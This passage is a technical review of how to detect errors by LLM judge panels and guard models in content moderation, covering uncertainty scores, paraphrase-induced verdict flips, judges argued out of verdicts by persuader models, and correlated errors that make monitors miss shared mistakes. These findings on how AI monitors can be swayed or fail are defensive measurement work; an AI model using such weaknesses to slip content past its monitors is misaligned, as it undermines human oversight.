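- Measurement cross-entropy, *C*, compares each judge's actual probability *p* with the prediction p̂, and averages −p ln p̂ − (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂) over the judges. It is high when a judge is unsure, and higher still when a judge confidently contradicts the rest.
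- Perturbation sensitivity, *S*, is how far the predicted probabilities move when the fitted effects of the altered conditions come in.

SCUR converts each signal into a percentile *z*, the share of a separate set of unlabelled items that score no higher. (For *S*, it computes one percentile for the shared effects and one for the judge-specific effects, and keeps the larger.) It then combines the percentiles:

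SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3).

Percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754 give a score of 0.794. One very high percentile is enough to raise the score. On one item, the human rater had preferred B but every judge chose A, so vote entropy was 0. The first two percentiles were an ordinary 0.652 and 0.482, but *S* was close to the highest in the reference set, and the score was 0.967.

*S* measures how far a typical swap would move an item with a given estimated preference. The condition effects are the same for every item, so *S* varies only with that preference. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the judges' answers on an item changed much. Their answers under altered conditions still affect *S* indirectly, because they help to estimate q_i.

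Ba and colleagues compared SCUR with four simpler scores, all computed from the judges' answers under the original conditions. Vote entropy and predictive entropy are defined above. Average token uncertainty is one minus each judge's token confidence, averaged over the judges. Dawid–Skene entropy uses a statistical model that estimates how often each judge confuses the two labels, assuming that judges err independently given the true label. The model uses these estimates to weight the votes, and the score is the entropy of the resulting probability.

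The five benchmarks were Chatbot Arena (which of two chatbot answers a person preferred), HaluEval (detecting made-up content), MMLU (exam questions), LLMBar (following instructions) and LLMEval² (pairs of answers with a known preference). The AUROCs for ranking the majority's errors, averaged over five random splits of the data, were:

| Benchmark | Judges | Majority's error rate | Vote entropy | Average token uncertainty | Dawid–Skene entropy | Predictive entropy | SCUR |
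|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 0.625 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.674 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 0.585 | 0.498 | 0.640 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 0.523 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

Vote entropy and average token uncertainty had similar mean AUROCs, at 0.629 and 0.632. Predictive entropy, which reflects both the judges' disagreement and their confidence, reached 0.673, and SCUR reached 0.702. When the operator accepted only the half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores, the error rate averaged 14.7% with SCUR and 17.4% with predictive entropy, compared with 27% for all verdicts.

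SCUR's advantage over predictive entropy is hard to interpret because the two often used different amounts of data. HaluEval and MMLU had no altered conditions, so both scores used the same answers, and SCUR led by only 0.004 and 0.007. On Chatbot Arena, SCUR could use twice as many judgments per item as the simpler scores. On LLMBar and LLMEval², it had 30 judgments per item, compared with 5 for the simpler scores. Averaging the judges' probabilities over all the conditions might have narrowed the gap. The LLMEval² figures are also very noisy because each test set had only 40 items, about eight of which were errors.

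SCUR also did better than the simpler scores on verdicts that most of the jury supported. Ba and colleagues compared items on which the same judges had voted the same way, so vote entropy could not distinguish them and had an AUROC of 0.5. On these items, SCUR averaged 0.693, average token uncertainty 0.621 and predictive entropy 0.610. Counting only votes therefore discards useful information in the probabilities, even when the jury is unanimous.

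None of the five benchmarks is a moderation task. HaluEval is probably the closest, because its judges look for a defect in a text, and SCUR improved least on predictive entropy there. If a moderation jury's logits are available, a sensible starting point is to average the judges' probabilities and rank posts by the entropy of the average. This method needs no fitted model or altered conditions, and it beat vote entropy on all five benchmarks.

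## Whether verdicts that change with wording tend to be wrong

Sending a post to a human because its verdict changed under rewording makes sense if four things are true:

1. The rewordings keep the post's meaning and its correct label.
2. A verdict that flips had weak support in the first place.
3. Weakly supported verdicts are wrong more often than others.
4. A human would do better than the machine on these posts.

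A verdict that flips when a post is reworded may still be right. The paraphrase may deserve a different verdict, the flip may come from noise, or a human may find the post just as hard to judge. Any of these can happen without the others. Researchers have mostly measured how often verdicts flip, and few have checked whether the flipped verdicts were wrong.

### Rewordings that change the right answer

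Rewording a text slightly can change how a moderator should treat it. The paper *Guarding the Meaning* lists paraphrases that Llama Guard 3 scored for safety, from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" scored 0.50, and the paraphrase "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so a moderator could reasonably remove it and allow the first.

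Another pair in the same list shows a real failure of the guard. A statement that mentally disabled people should live apart from society scored 0.26. A more polite version, which recommended the same separation for their own protection, scored 0.87. Both statements should get the same label, but counting flips doesn't distinguish this pair from the other one.

Filters catch only some of the bad paraphrases. The Qualcomm researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write the paraphrases and then judge whether each one kept the meaning. They tested the model's judgments on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of 4 or more. The published counts imply that it accepted about 27% of the pairs that fell just short of 4, with ratings above 3.

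The share of accepted paraphrases that are bad depends on how often the paraphraser writes bad ones. Suppose 70% of its output is good and the rest are near misses. The judge accepts 57% of good pairs and 27% of near misses, so about 83% of the accepted versions would be good. About half of posts with four accepted versions would have at least one bad one. A stricter cut-off on the judge's confidence raised precision to 92%, but it rejected more than 90% of the good pairs.

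*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, avoids paraphrases because a small change in wording can legitimately decide whether a text breaks a particular policy. Instead, it adds a random string of 64 characters to the judge's instructions, with a note to ignore it. A change in verdict caused by the string can't be a response to new meaning. But this method doesn't test whether the verdict depends on one phrase in the post.

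Other researchers vary the wording more freely than an escalation rule should. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten versions of each chatbot response. One version endorsed its conclusion more strongly than the original, and another was more cautious. Both kept the facts, but if the response is financial advice, a judge could reasonably call the cautious version safe and the emphatic one unsafe.

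Paraphrasing can also make a text easier to classify. Shroff had two small language models rewrite 5,000 Yelp reviews, then classified the sentiment of the originals and the rewrites with a model trained on tweets. Accuracy was 82.2% on the originals, 88.0% on Qwen3.5-4B's rewrites and 86.0% on Gemma4-E4B's. Shroff argues that rewriting helped by removing odd formatting and personal idioms, leaving shorter and more typical statements of opinion.

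Rewritten versions of a text may resemble each other more than they resemble the original, so a classifier could give all of them one verdict and the original another. The spread among the rewordings would then be zero, and only a comparison with the original would show the disagreement. In content moderation, rewriting might make a slur easier to detect by correcting deliberate misspellings, or harder to detect by replacing it with a polite term.

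### How often guard models flip

The Qualcomm researchers measured how paraphrasing a response flips the verdicts of six open guard models. Their prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, many of them toxic. Qwen wrote responses to these prompts and then paraphrased the responses, and each guard scored every version. A response counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of the 0.5 threshold from the original. The researchers grouped the responses by the original's safety score as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) or confidently safe (0.75 or more).

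| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

High flip rates are expected in the ambiguous band, where a small change in score is enough to cross the threshold. But safety scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both mean a token confidence of 0.9, yet confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped at least 46 times as often as confident "safe" ones. Rewording therefore showed a difference between these verdicts that token confidence did not.

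This could mean that the guards had weak grounds for many of their "unsafe" verdicts, or that the paraphraser, Qwen, softened toxic responses. Language models tend to write politely, so Qwen would probably make a toxic sentence milder more often than a harmless one toxic. The paper can't separate these explanations, because nobody labelled the paraphrases as safe or unsafe.

The percentages for "unsafe" verdicts also seem to come from very few responses. For example, 35.7% could be 5 flips out of 14, and 60% could be 3 out of 5. Counting a response as flipped when any paraphrase changes its verdict also raises the rates. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 7% chance of flipping the verdict, about half of all responses would count as flipped.

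The rates also depend heavily on style. Rewriting responses as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama or pirate talk raised the flip rate for confidently safe responses from under 1% to between 6% and 49%. A flip rate is therefore not a fixed property of a guard, since a paraphraser that changes the style more will flip more of the same verdicts.

### Weak support, large shifts and noise

A verdict can flip because it had weak support, meaning a small gap between the logits for the two possible verdicts, or because the rewording shifted that gap unusually far. When Hu reworded a moderation policy, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 49%. A shift that large overturns many verdicts that would seem safe to act on if ranked by token confidence.

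Other verdicts change because of random variation in the judge, which *JudgeSense* measures by running the same phrasing repeatedly. Across 25 judges, verdicts agreed less between rewordings than between repeated runs on all four tasks, but the difference was large enough to matter in practice on only two. Agreement fell by 0.181 when judges gave ratings on a scale, and by 0.057 on the next most affected task.

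*Jagged Judges* has a similar baseline. Nine recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged texts from six datasets covering safety, toxicity, machine-written text and political answers. The models judged the political answers on two criteria, and they gave both a two-way verdict and a five-point rating for every criterion, which made 14 judging tasks. The researchers repeated each judgment ten times unchanged at temperature 0 (where the model allowed it) and ten times with a new random string. They also presented two opposing arguments in both orders.

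Each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts on average across these three tests. Much of that was noise, since repeating the input unchanged altered 4.9% of verdicts on average across the nine judges. Adding random strings raised this to 6.8%, though the rate for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, the least stable judge, was almost the same with the strings (11.8%) as without them (11.7%). The rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose borderline texts for most of the datasets.

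### Training a guard not to flip

If flips and errors had the same cause, training a guard to be consistent should also make it more accurate. The Qualcomm researchers tried this without human labels. For each set of paraphrases, they computed one target score from the guard's own scores, then trained the guard to give every paraphrase that score.

The choice of target mattered. Using the mean or median made flips much rarer but lowered accuracy by about 1% on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels. The scores had drifted upwards, and some of the trained guards no longer rated any response as confidently unsafe, which can make flips rarer without making verdicts more accurate.

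Their preferred target depends on the shape of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. Otherwise it is a little below the middle. This was the result:

| Guard | Average flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.26 → 0.18 |
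| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.48 → 0.42 |

The average flip rate weights the three confidence bands equally, so it mostly reflects the two unstable bands, no matter how few responses they contain.

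Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, which suggests that some flips came from faults that also cause errors. The gains were small compared with the fall in flips. ShieldGemma 2B's flips fell by four-fifths, but it was still wrong on about half of the test set. Calibration improved for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about half for the larger Granite model and nearly doubled for the smaller one. Both Granite guards had been well calibrated before the training.

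The paper also reports that temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous band from 50% to 3%, and presents this as a deeper link between calibration and consistency. But its appendix proves that temperature scaling can't add or remove a flip at a threshold of 0.5. The rate fell because scaling moved responses with confident scores into the band, and these rarely flip.

The researchers counted flips on ToxiGen responses, for which they had no correct labels, and measured accuracy on a different dataset. So an operator can't tell from these figures whether a flipped verdict is wrong 20% of the time or 60%.

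### Evidence that flipped verdicts are wrong more often

If two versions of a post have the same correct label and get different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, but it may be the verdict on the rewording. The Qualcomm researchers also wrote about 20 harmless, polite refusals by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.98, but in at least one conversation that reply scored almost 0.99 below the standard refusal. The verdict on the standard refusal was right, so sending it to a reviewer would have wasted time.

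Shroff's sentiment results allow a rough estimate of how often the original verdict is the wrong one. Qwen's rewriting changed the label of 573 of the 5,000 reviews and made about 290 more labels correct. If *b* labels went from right to wrong, then *b* + 290 went from wrong to right. Together these can't exceed 573, so *b* is at most 141. At least 432 of the 573 reviews, or 75%, must have had a wrong label originally, compared with 17.8% of all reviews. (Shroff splits the changes into 291 improvements and 282 losses, but that would have raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.)

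Those 432 reviews make up almost half of the classifier's 890 errors. Shroff also set aside the 700 reviews with a confidence below 0.6, which contained about 411 errors. A single rewording therefore picked out fewer reviews than low confidence did, but at least as many errors.

The test was unusually favourable to rewording, because the rewritten reviews were easier for this classifier than the originals. In that situation, an operator would do better to adopt the new labels than to escalate the old ones. Of the 573 changed labels, 25% to 49% were still wrong after rewriting, compared with 12% of all labels. A changed label was still a warning sign, but a much weaker one. Classifying sentiment is also a simpler task than moderation.

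The closest test on safety verdicts is in Weng, Li and Martin's *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026). They tested seven models that read both images and text on UnsafeBench (2,037 test images) and HoliSafe-Bench (4,031 images paired with questions). Each model judged every input under 15 versions of the instructions. The inputs stayed the same, so a bad paraphrase couldn't have changed the content being judged.

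The standard deviation of the "unsafe" probability across the 15 versions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Some versions allowed a short explanation after the verdict, but this difference in format accounted for only 13% of the variance. The rest came from differences in phrasing between versions with the same output rules.

Weng and colleagues sorted the inputs by this standard deviation for each of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In all 14, the tenth of inputs with the most spread had a higher mistake rate (44% to 53%) than the tenth with the least (13% to 40%).

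Part of that gap is arithmetic. The mistake rate is an average over the 15 versions, so an input that splits them 8 to 7 has a mistake rate close to 50% whichever label is correct. An operator needs to know how often the majority verdict is wrong. The published averages allow an estimate. Let *m* be the mistake rate, *d* the average share of versions in the minority, and *e* the share of inputs on which the majority is wrong. If the splits are about equally close whether the majority is right or wrong, then

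m = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d, so e = (m − d) / (1 − 2d).

For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the high-spread tenth had *m* = 0.458 and *d* = 0.357, which gives a majority error rate of *e* = 0.35. The low-spread tenth had *m* = 0.166 and *d* = 0.013, which gives *e* = 0.16. The same calculation for all 14 combinations gives majority error rates of 31% to 62% in the high-spread tenth and 13% to 37% in the low-spread tenth. The rate is higher in the high-spread tenth for every combination, so spread is still linked to error after the correction.

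Spread was still a poor way to decide which verdicts to withhold. Weng and colleagues took verdicts from the average probability across versions and ranked them in three ways: by the standard deviation across versions, by the entropy of the average probability, and by how close one selected version's probability was to 0.5. Over coverage levels from 50% to 100%, entropy had the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in 11 of the 14 cases, standard deviation in two, and the single version in one. At coverage above 90%, entropy was best in nine cases, standard deviation in five, and the single version in none. Like mutual information, the standard deviation is low when every version scores an input near 0.5, so it fails to flag those inputs as uncertain.

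This evidence concerns images and reworded instructions, and Weng and colleagues don't report an AUROC for detecting errors. Literature searches found no study that reports an AUROC for using rewording spread to detect errors in text moderation or in the monitoring of AI systems, though one may exist. For now, the claim that rewording posts exposes wrong moderation verdicts depends on results from related tasks.

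### Instability under challenge

*Jagged Judges* uses changes in verdicts to predict something other than error. After each judge gave its first verdict, the researchers challenged it by expressing mild doubt, offering a counterargument, citing an expert, or claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest test, another language model argued with the judge for up to ten turns. Depending on the task, 62% to 91% of verdicts changed in response to at least one of three such models.

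The researchers then tested which cheap measurements, taken before any challenge, could predict which texts would have unstable verdicts. They used rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, and averaged its absolute value over tasks and types of challenge:

| Measurement before any challenge | Correlation with instability |
|---|---|
| Size of the majority among the nine judges | 0.59 |
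| Agreement across repeated runs | 0.42 |
| Agreement when the arguments change order | 0.37 |

Disagreement between judges was thus a better sign of an unstable verdict than a judge's disagreement with itself. Stability under one kind of test is also a poor guide to stability under another. Claude 4.6 Opus had the most stable verdicts under repetition and reordering, yet it was the fourth easiest judge to persuade under sustained pressure.

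A verdict may well be right even if someone can argue a judge out of it. On the five datasets with correct labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges were away from the correct label, as were 70% of the changes when a persuader model adapted its arguments. When there are only two possible verdicts, a change away from the correct label means the first verdict was right.

Whether unstable verdicts are more likely to be wrong depends on how accurate the judges are overall. If 80% of all first verdicts are right but only 60% of the unstable ones are, the unstable ones are wrong twice as often as average. If the overall figure is also 60%, they are wrong no more often than the rest. The correlations in the table can't settle this because they measure only whether verdicts change.

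### High agreement with little information

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured consistency across safety criteria and languages. Six judges, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, answered six yes-or-no questions about each chatbot response, such as whether it was safe, helpful or a refusal. One group of responses answered requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas, and the other concerned violence, crime and similar harms.

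When the researchers paraphrased the advice, each judge's safety verdicts matched 78% to 99% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.08 to 0.65. It is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Command-A's verdicts matched 98.4% of the time, but their alpha was 0.08. These figures imply that it gave one of the two labels, presumably "unsafe", about 1% of the time. When one version of a response got that label, another version of the same response got it only about 9% of the time. Haiku's verdicts matched less often, at 84.8%, but their alpha was 0.65. Haiku used both labels regularly, and when one version of a response got the less common label, another version also got it about 76% of the time.

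An operator who looks only at the overall flip rate would prefer Command-A, although its rare "unsafe" verdicts almost always flip when the wording changes. Computing the flip rate separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, as the Qualcomm researchers did, is more useful.

Translation had similar effects. Gemini labelled one response safe in English but labelled its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, which the English version also lacked. The judges also disagreed with one another about the advice. In English, their safety verdicts matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.60 for the violent and criminal content.

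The study has no correct labels, so it can't show which verdicts were wrong. The advice may not have had a correct label at all. Haiku called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges apparently applied a different standard, and the judges' instructions allowed either.

### Posts that are hard for people too

Escalation improves accuracy only where the reviewer is right more often than the machine. The formula from Kivlichan and colleagues assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Without that assumption, the gain in overall accuracy is

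share of cases reviewed × (reviewers' accuracy − machine's accuracy on those cases).

Suppose reviewers see 20% of posts, and the machine is right on 60% of these. Overall accuracy rises by 7 percentage points if the reviewers are right on 95% of them, but by only 1 point if they are right on 65%.

Some evidence suggests that unstable verdicts often concern posts that people also find hard. WildGuard, one of the datasets in *Jagged Judges*, records whether its three human annotators agreed. When told that other reviewers disagreed, judges changed 27% of their two-way verdicts on texts where the annotators were unanimous and 37% on texts where they were split. The study didn't challenge human reviewers in the same way, so it doesn't show whether they would have been steadier.

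*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether disagreement among differently instructed copies of a model predicts disagreement among people, rather than model error. It used 1,000 items from a hate speech collection that keeps every annotator's rating. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano judged each item, with instructions that stressed harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Entropy over the five votes identified the quarter of items with the most human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for ten repeated answers from one copy and 0.61 for stated confidence.

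These instructions changed the judge's priorities, not just the wording, so splits were common. The copies split 3 to 2 on 76% of the items, and escalating every such split would overwhelm reviewers. To escalate fewer items, Wawer and Chudziak also compared the copies' reasons. Human disagreement was highest, averaging 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the 127 cases where the copies gave similar reasons but split on the verdict. It averaged 0.73 where both reasons and verdicts differed. Using the reasons as well as the votes raised the AUROC to 0.72. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions.

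One item read, "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The verdict was to remove it in the copies that stressed harm and community norms, and to keep it in those that stressed free expression and the law. A reviewer who sees only this sentence doesn't know who "these people" are and can't judge it better than the model, but might be able to with the rest of the conversation.

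Wawer and Chudziak recommend human review for such cases anyway. A reasonable argument for this is that where people's values differ, a platform may want a person to be responsible for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. An operator who wants to correct as many mistakes as possible would instead look for posts that are easy for people and hard for the machine.

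Reviewers can also make verdicts worse for particular groups. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) measured the uncertainty of 11 models on messages labelled by women and by non-white annotators. Some models predicted these groups' labels accurately but with low confidence. A rule based on uncertainty would send many of these correct verdicts to human reviewers, who may overturn them if they don't share the annotators' background.

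### Ambiguity and ignorance

A verdict can be unstable because the post is ambiguous, meaning that the text and the policy don't determine the answer. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and a better model couldn't remove it. Instability can also come from gaps in what the model has learned, which cause epistemic uncertainty that more training could remove.

Researchers disagree about what the spread across rewordings measures. Cox and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as a generalization error. Two questions that mean the same thing have the same answer, so a model that answers them differently has failed to apply what it knows to a new phrasing. On this view, the spread measures the model's ignorance.

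Other results suggest that verdicts may change with wording because the text is ambiguous. Scherrer and colleagues, cited in *Jagged Judges*, found that language models were more sensitive to wording on ambiguous moral questions than on clear ones. *Jagged Judges* concludes from disagreement among annotators that instability partly measures ambiguity in the text.

A verdict can change with wording because the post is ambiguous or because the model lacks relevant knowledge. On an ambiguous post, even a well-informed model has a logit gap near zero, so almost any change of phrasing can flip the verdict. On a clear post, a well-informed model has a wide logit gap, so a fair paraphrase would flip the verdict only if the model lacked knowledge it needed. An operator who sees only the flip can't tell which of these caused it.

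Mutual information doesn't help to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Wawer and Chudziak object that judges can disagree because of different values, missing context, sensitivity to instructions or chance. The formula uses only the judges' probabilities, so two posts with the same probabilities get the same result, whatever caused the disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak also cite research in which estimates of the two kinds were strongly correlated in practice, although the formula is supposed to separate them.

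### Three posts with the same spread

Three invented posts show what a guard's flag probabilities leave out. The guard scores each post and four rewordings of it. For all three posts, it gives the original a flag probability of 0.9 and the rewordings 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean for each post is therefore 0.6 and the total variance is 0.24, with 0.104 within wordings and 0.136 between them. The variance between wordings is 57% of the total, and this share is usually read as epistemic uncertainty.

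In one post, someone greets a group of friends with a slur that people in their community often use affectionately. Rewordings that keep the greeting short score high, and those that spell out the affection score low. If nothing in the post shows who is speaking to whom, even a better model couldn't settle the verdict from the text alone. A reviewer who can see the account and the conversation might be able to, if the policy says when such use is allowed. If the policy doesn't say, the platform has to decide before anyone can call the flag right or wrong.

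Another post is a harmless complaint about the weather in a dialect that was rare in the guard's training data. Rewordings close to the dialect score high and those in standard English score low, much as rewriting helped the classifier in Shroff's test. The meaning is clear to anyone who speaks the dialect, so the scores vary because the guard saw too little of it in training, and the flag is wrong. A reviewer who speaks the dialect would correct the flag at once, but one who doesn't could easily make the same mistake.

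The last post, "You'll be sorry you ever spoke to me," is a plain threat. Two of the four paraphrases turned it into a remark about regretting a conversation, and the filter accepted both. The guard classified every version correctly. The spread comes entirely from the paraphraser, not from ambiguity in the post or a gap in the guard's knowledge, so a human reviewer would only confirm the flag.

Further tests can separate these causes. If the spread disappears when the guard also sees the surrounding conversation, the post lacked context. If it disappears with a guard trained on the dialect, the first guard lacked knowledge. If it disappears when a person writes the paraphrases, the paraphraser caused it. These tests take too long to run on every flagged post, but an operator can run them on a sample to learn which cause is most common. Showing reviewers the rewordings next to the original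 is quicker, because they can easily spot a softened threat when they see both versions.

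## Errors that leave no spread

A stable error is a wrong verdict that stays the same when an operator rewords the post, samples again or switches to another model. Its spread is zero, so any rule that escalates the most variable verdicts will rank it last, along with the easiest correct verdicts.

### Where stable errors come from

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If a phrase appears mostly in hostile posts online, they will all tend to classify it as hostile, and a paraphrase with the same meaning won't change the classification. Ba and colleagues list preference training, safety policies and internet writing norms as other things judges may share. They use the term "correlation collapse" for a panel that looks confident only because its members have the same bias.

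Guards trained on the same public datasets also pick up the same labelling conventions. If annotators marked every mention of suicide as unsafe, all these guards may flag a post that recommends a helpline. Gaps in the shared data affect all of these guards too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on content built around written safety policies. In its Instagram section, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Two guards that each miss most of a category must miss some of the same posts, however different the guards are. If each misses 80% of the posts, at least 60% get past both.

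Other stable errors come from what the judges receive. Suppose a platform allows users to quote a slur when they report abuse, but the judges' instructions omit this exception. Every judge will then flag the quotation. Leaving the rest of the conversation out of every judge's input has the same effect.

### Mistakes that a model repeats in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often a model repeats the same mistake. They compared each model's greedy answer with 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

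The share of errors that resampling can't detect therefore grows as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones per 1,000 questions, and a larger model makes 50 of each. The larger model makes 60% fewer errors, but the self-consistent share rises from 20% to 50%.

The low sampling temperature probably inflates the count of self-consistent errors. With two possible answers, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 appears in all 15 samples 21% of the time at temperature 1 and 83% of the time at temperature 0.5. Token probabilities could still indicate doubt when all the samples agree, but they did so poorly in these tests. Across four models and two datasets, their AUROC was 0.46 to 0.63 for self-consistent errors and 0.65 to 0.86 for inconsistent ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to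 0.54 for self-consistent ones, as expected for errors selected for their lack of variation.

### Effective votes

When several judges share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. A formula from survey statistics puts a figure on this. Score each judge's verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's scores across posts, and ρ the correlation between any two judges' scores. For *n* judges, the variance of the summed scores is nσ² from the individual judges plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

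σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For *m* independent judges, the variance of the average is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent votes. A hundred such judges count as 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/ρ = 2. At a correlation of 0.1, nine judges would count as 5.

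The formula also applies to repeated votes from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes count as 1.04 independent votes. For the smallest of these judges, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict a majority vote's accuracy or mean that two judges could replace a panel of nine. If errors become concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote gets worse.

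An operator who escalates disagreements also needs to know how many of one judge's errors a second judge would expose. If both judges have error rate *e*, the chance that the second is right when the first is wrong is

(1 − ρ)(1 − e).

If two judges each have a 10% error rate, the second disagrees with 90% of the first judge's errors when their errors are independent, but with only 45% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The share of posts on which they disagree falls from 18% to 9%. The first judge is wrong in half of the disagreements in both cases, so each disagreement is as informative with correlated errors as with independent ones, but more errors produce no disagreement.

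### Correlations on moderation and language tasks

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label 1,000 comments from CivilComments as toxic or not, and used the majority view of at least 50 people per comment as the correct answer. The 32 judges were worth 1.68 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.58. They drew equal numbers of comments from five bands of human toxicity ratings, so borderline comments were much more common than in ordinary traffic. If the models are all stricter than most people, they will make the same mistakes on those comments.

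*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict lowered it to 1.94.

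Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Disagreement was still a useful warning, because verdicts with any dissent were wrong 36.9% of the time. The published counts imply that the majority was wrong on 280 items and that at least one judge dissented on 251 of them. Catching all 251 would have meant reviewing the 681 items on which the judges disagreed.

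*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows a similar pattern with 15 models. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. Large panels are seldom all wrong together, but an operator who reviews only close votes will miss many of the errors that drew one or two dissents.

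### Whether better models share more errors

Several studies find that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. When the only options are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong verdicts always match, so the useful figure is how often both judges are wrong.

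Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity rose with accuracy, which they see as a danger if people come to rely on AI judges as the remaining mistakes become harder to find. They found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A monitor similar to the model it checks might therefore pass errors that it would make itself.

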